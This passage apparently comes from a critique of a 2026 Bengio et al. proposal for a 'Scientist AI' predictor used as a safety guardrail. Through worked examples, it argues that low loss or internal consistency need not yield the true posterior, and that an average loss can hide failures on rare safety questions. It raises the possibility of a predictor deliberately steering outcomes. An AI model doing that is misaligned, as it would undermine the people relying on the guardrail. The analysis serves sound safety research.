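A loss of zero also doesn't show that the prior or the set of theories is right. If the real coin lands heads 95% of the time, the posterior will settle on the 75% coin as tosses accumulate. A network that matches this posterior exactly has a balance loss of zero but an excess log loss of 0.144 nats per toss. Bengio and colleagues assume that their set of explanations includes a correct one, and argue that this is reasonable because the set covers anything a computer program could express. However, a network trained with limited computation can search only a tiny part of that set.

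The 2026 paper also describes training as removing inconsistencies between a predictor's probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives A a probability of 50%, B a probability of 80% if A is true, and both together 30%. The first two figures imply 40% for both, so the inconsistency, measured as the squared logarithm of 40/30, is 0.083. Changing the 30% to 40% would reduce it to zero, even if all three probabilities ignored the evidence. Consistency therefore identifies the posterior only if the predictor must also be consistent with the prior and the data.

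This is harder for a Scientist AI than for coins. Scoring a theory requires calculating the probability it gives to all the data, and nobody knows how to do that exactly for theories written in ordinary language. In the proposed design, the predictor itself estimates the probabilities of the statements in an explanation, so a low loss might mainly show that its estimates are consistent with each other.

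### Selection and rare questions

In response to worries about approximation, Bengio and colleagues argue that safety also depends on how training selects predictors. A predictor with too little computation will make mistakes, but if training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, nothing pushes those mistakes towards a harmful goal. This is a reasonable argument that the predictor won't deliberately steer outcomes, and it doesn't require J to be close to zero. It gives less reason to trust the predictor as a guardrail, because accidentally failing to recognise a danger can be just as harmful as doing so deliberately.

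Another objection is that J is an average, so it can be small even if the predictor does badly on rare questions. The paper acknowledges that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some of them, and it requires questions about safety to make up at least a set share of training. If that share is 1% and J, measured as an average KL divergence, is 0.001 nats, the average on safety questions could still be as high as 0.1 nats. Giving a probability of 0.01% when the posterior is 5% adds a divergence of about 0.26 nats on that question, so the predictor could make that mistake on more than a third of safety questions.
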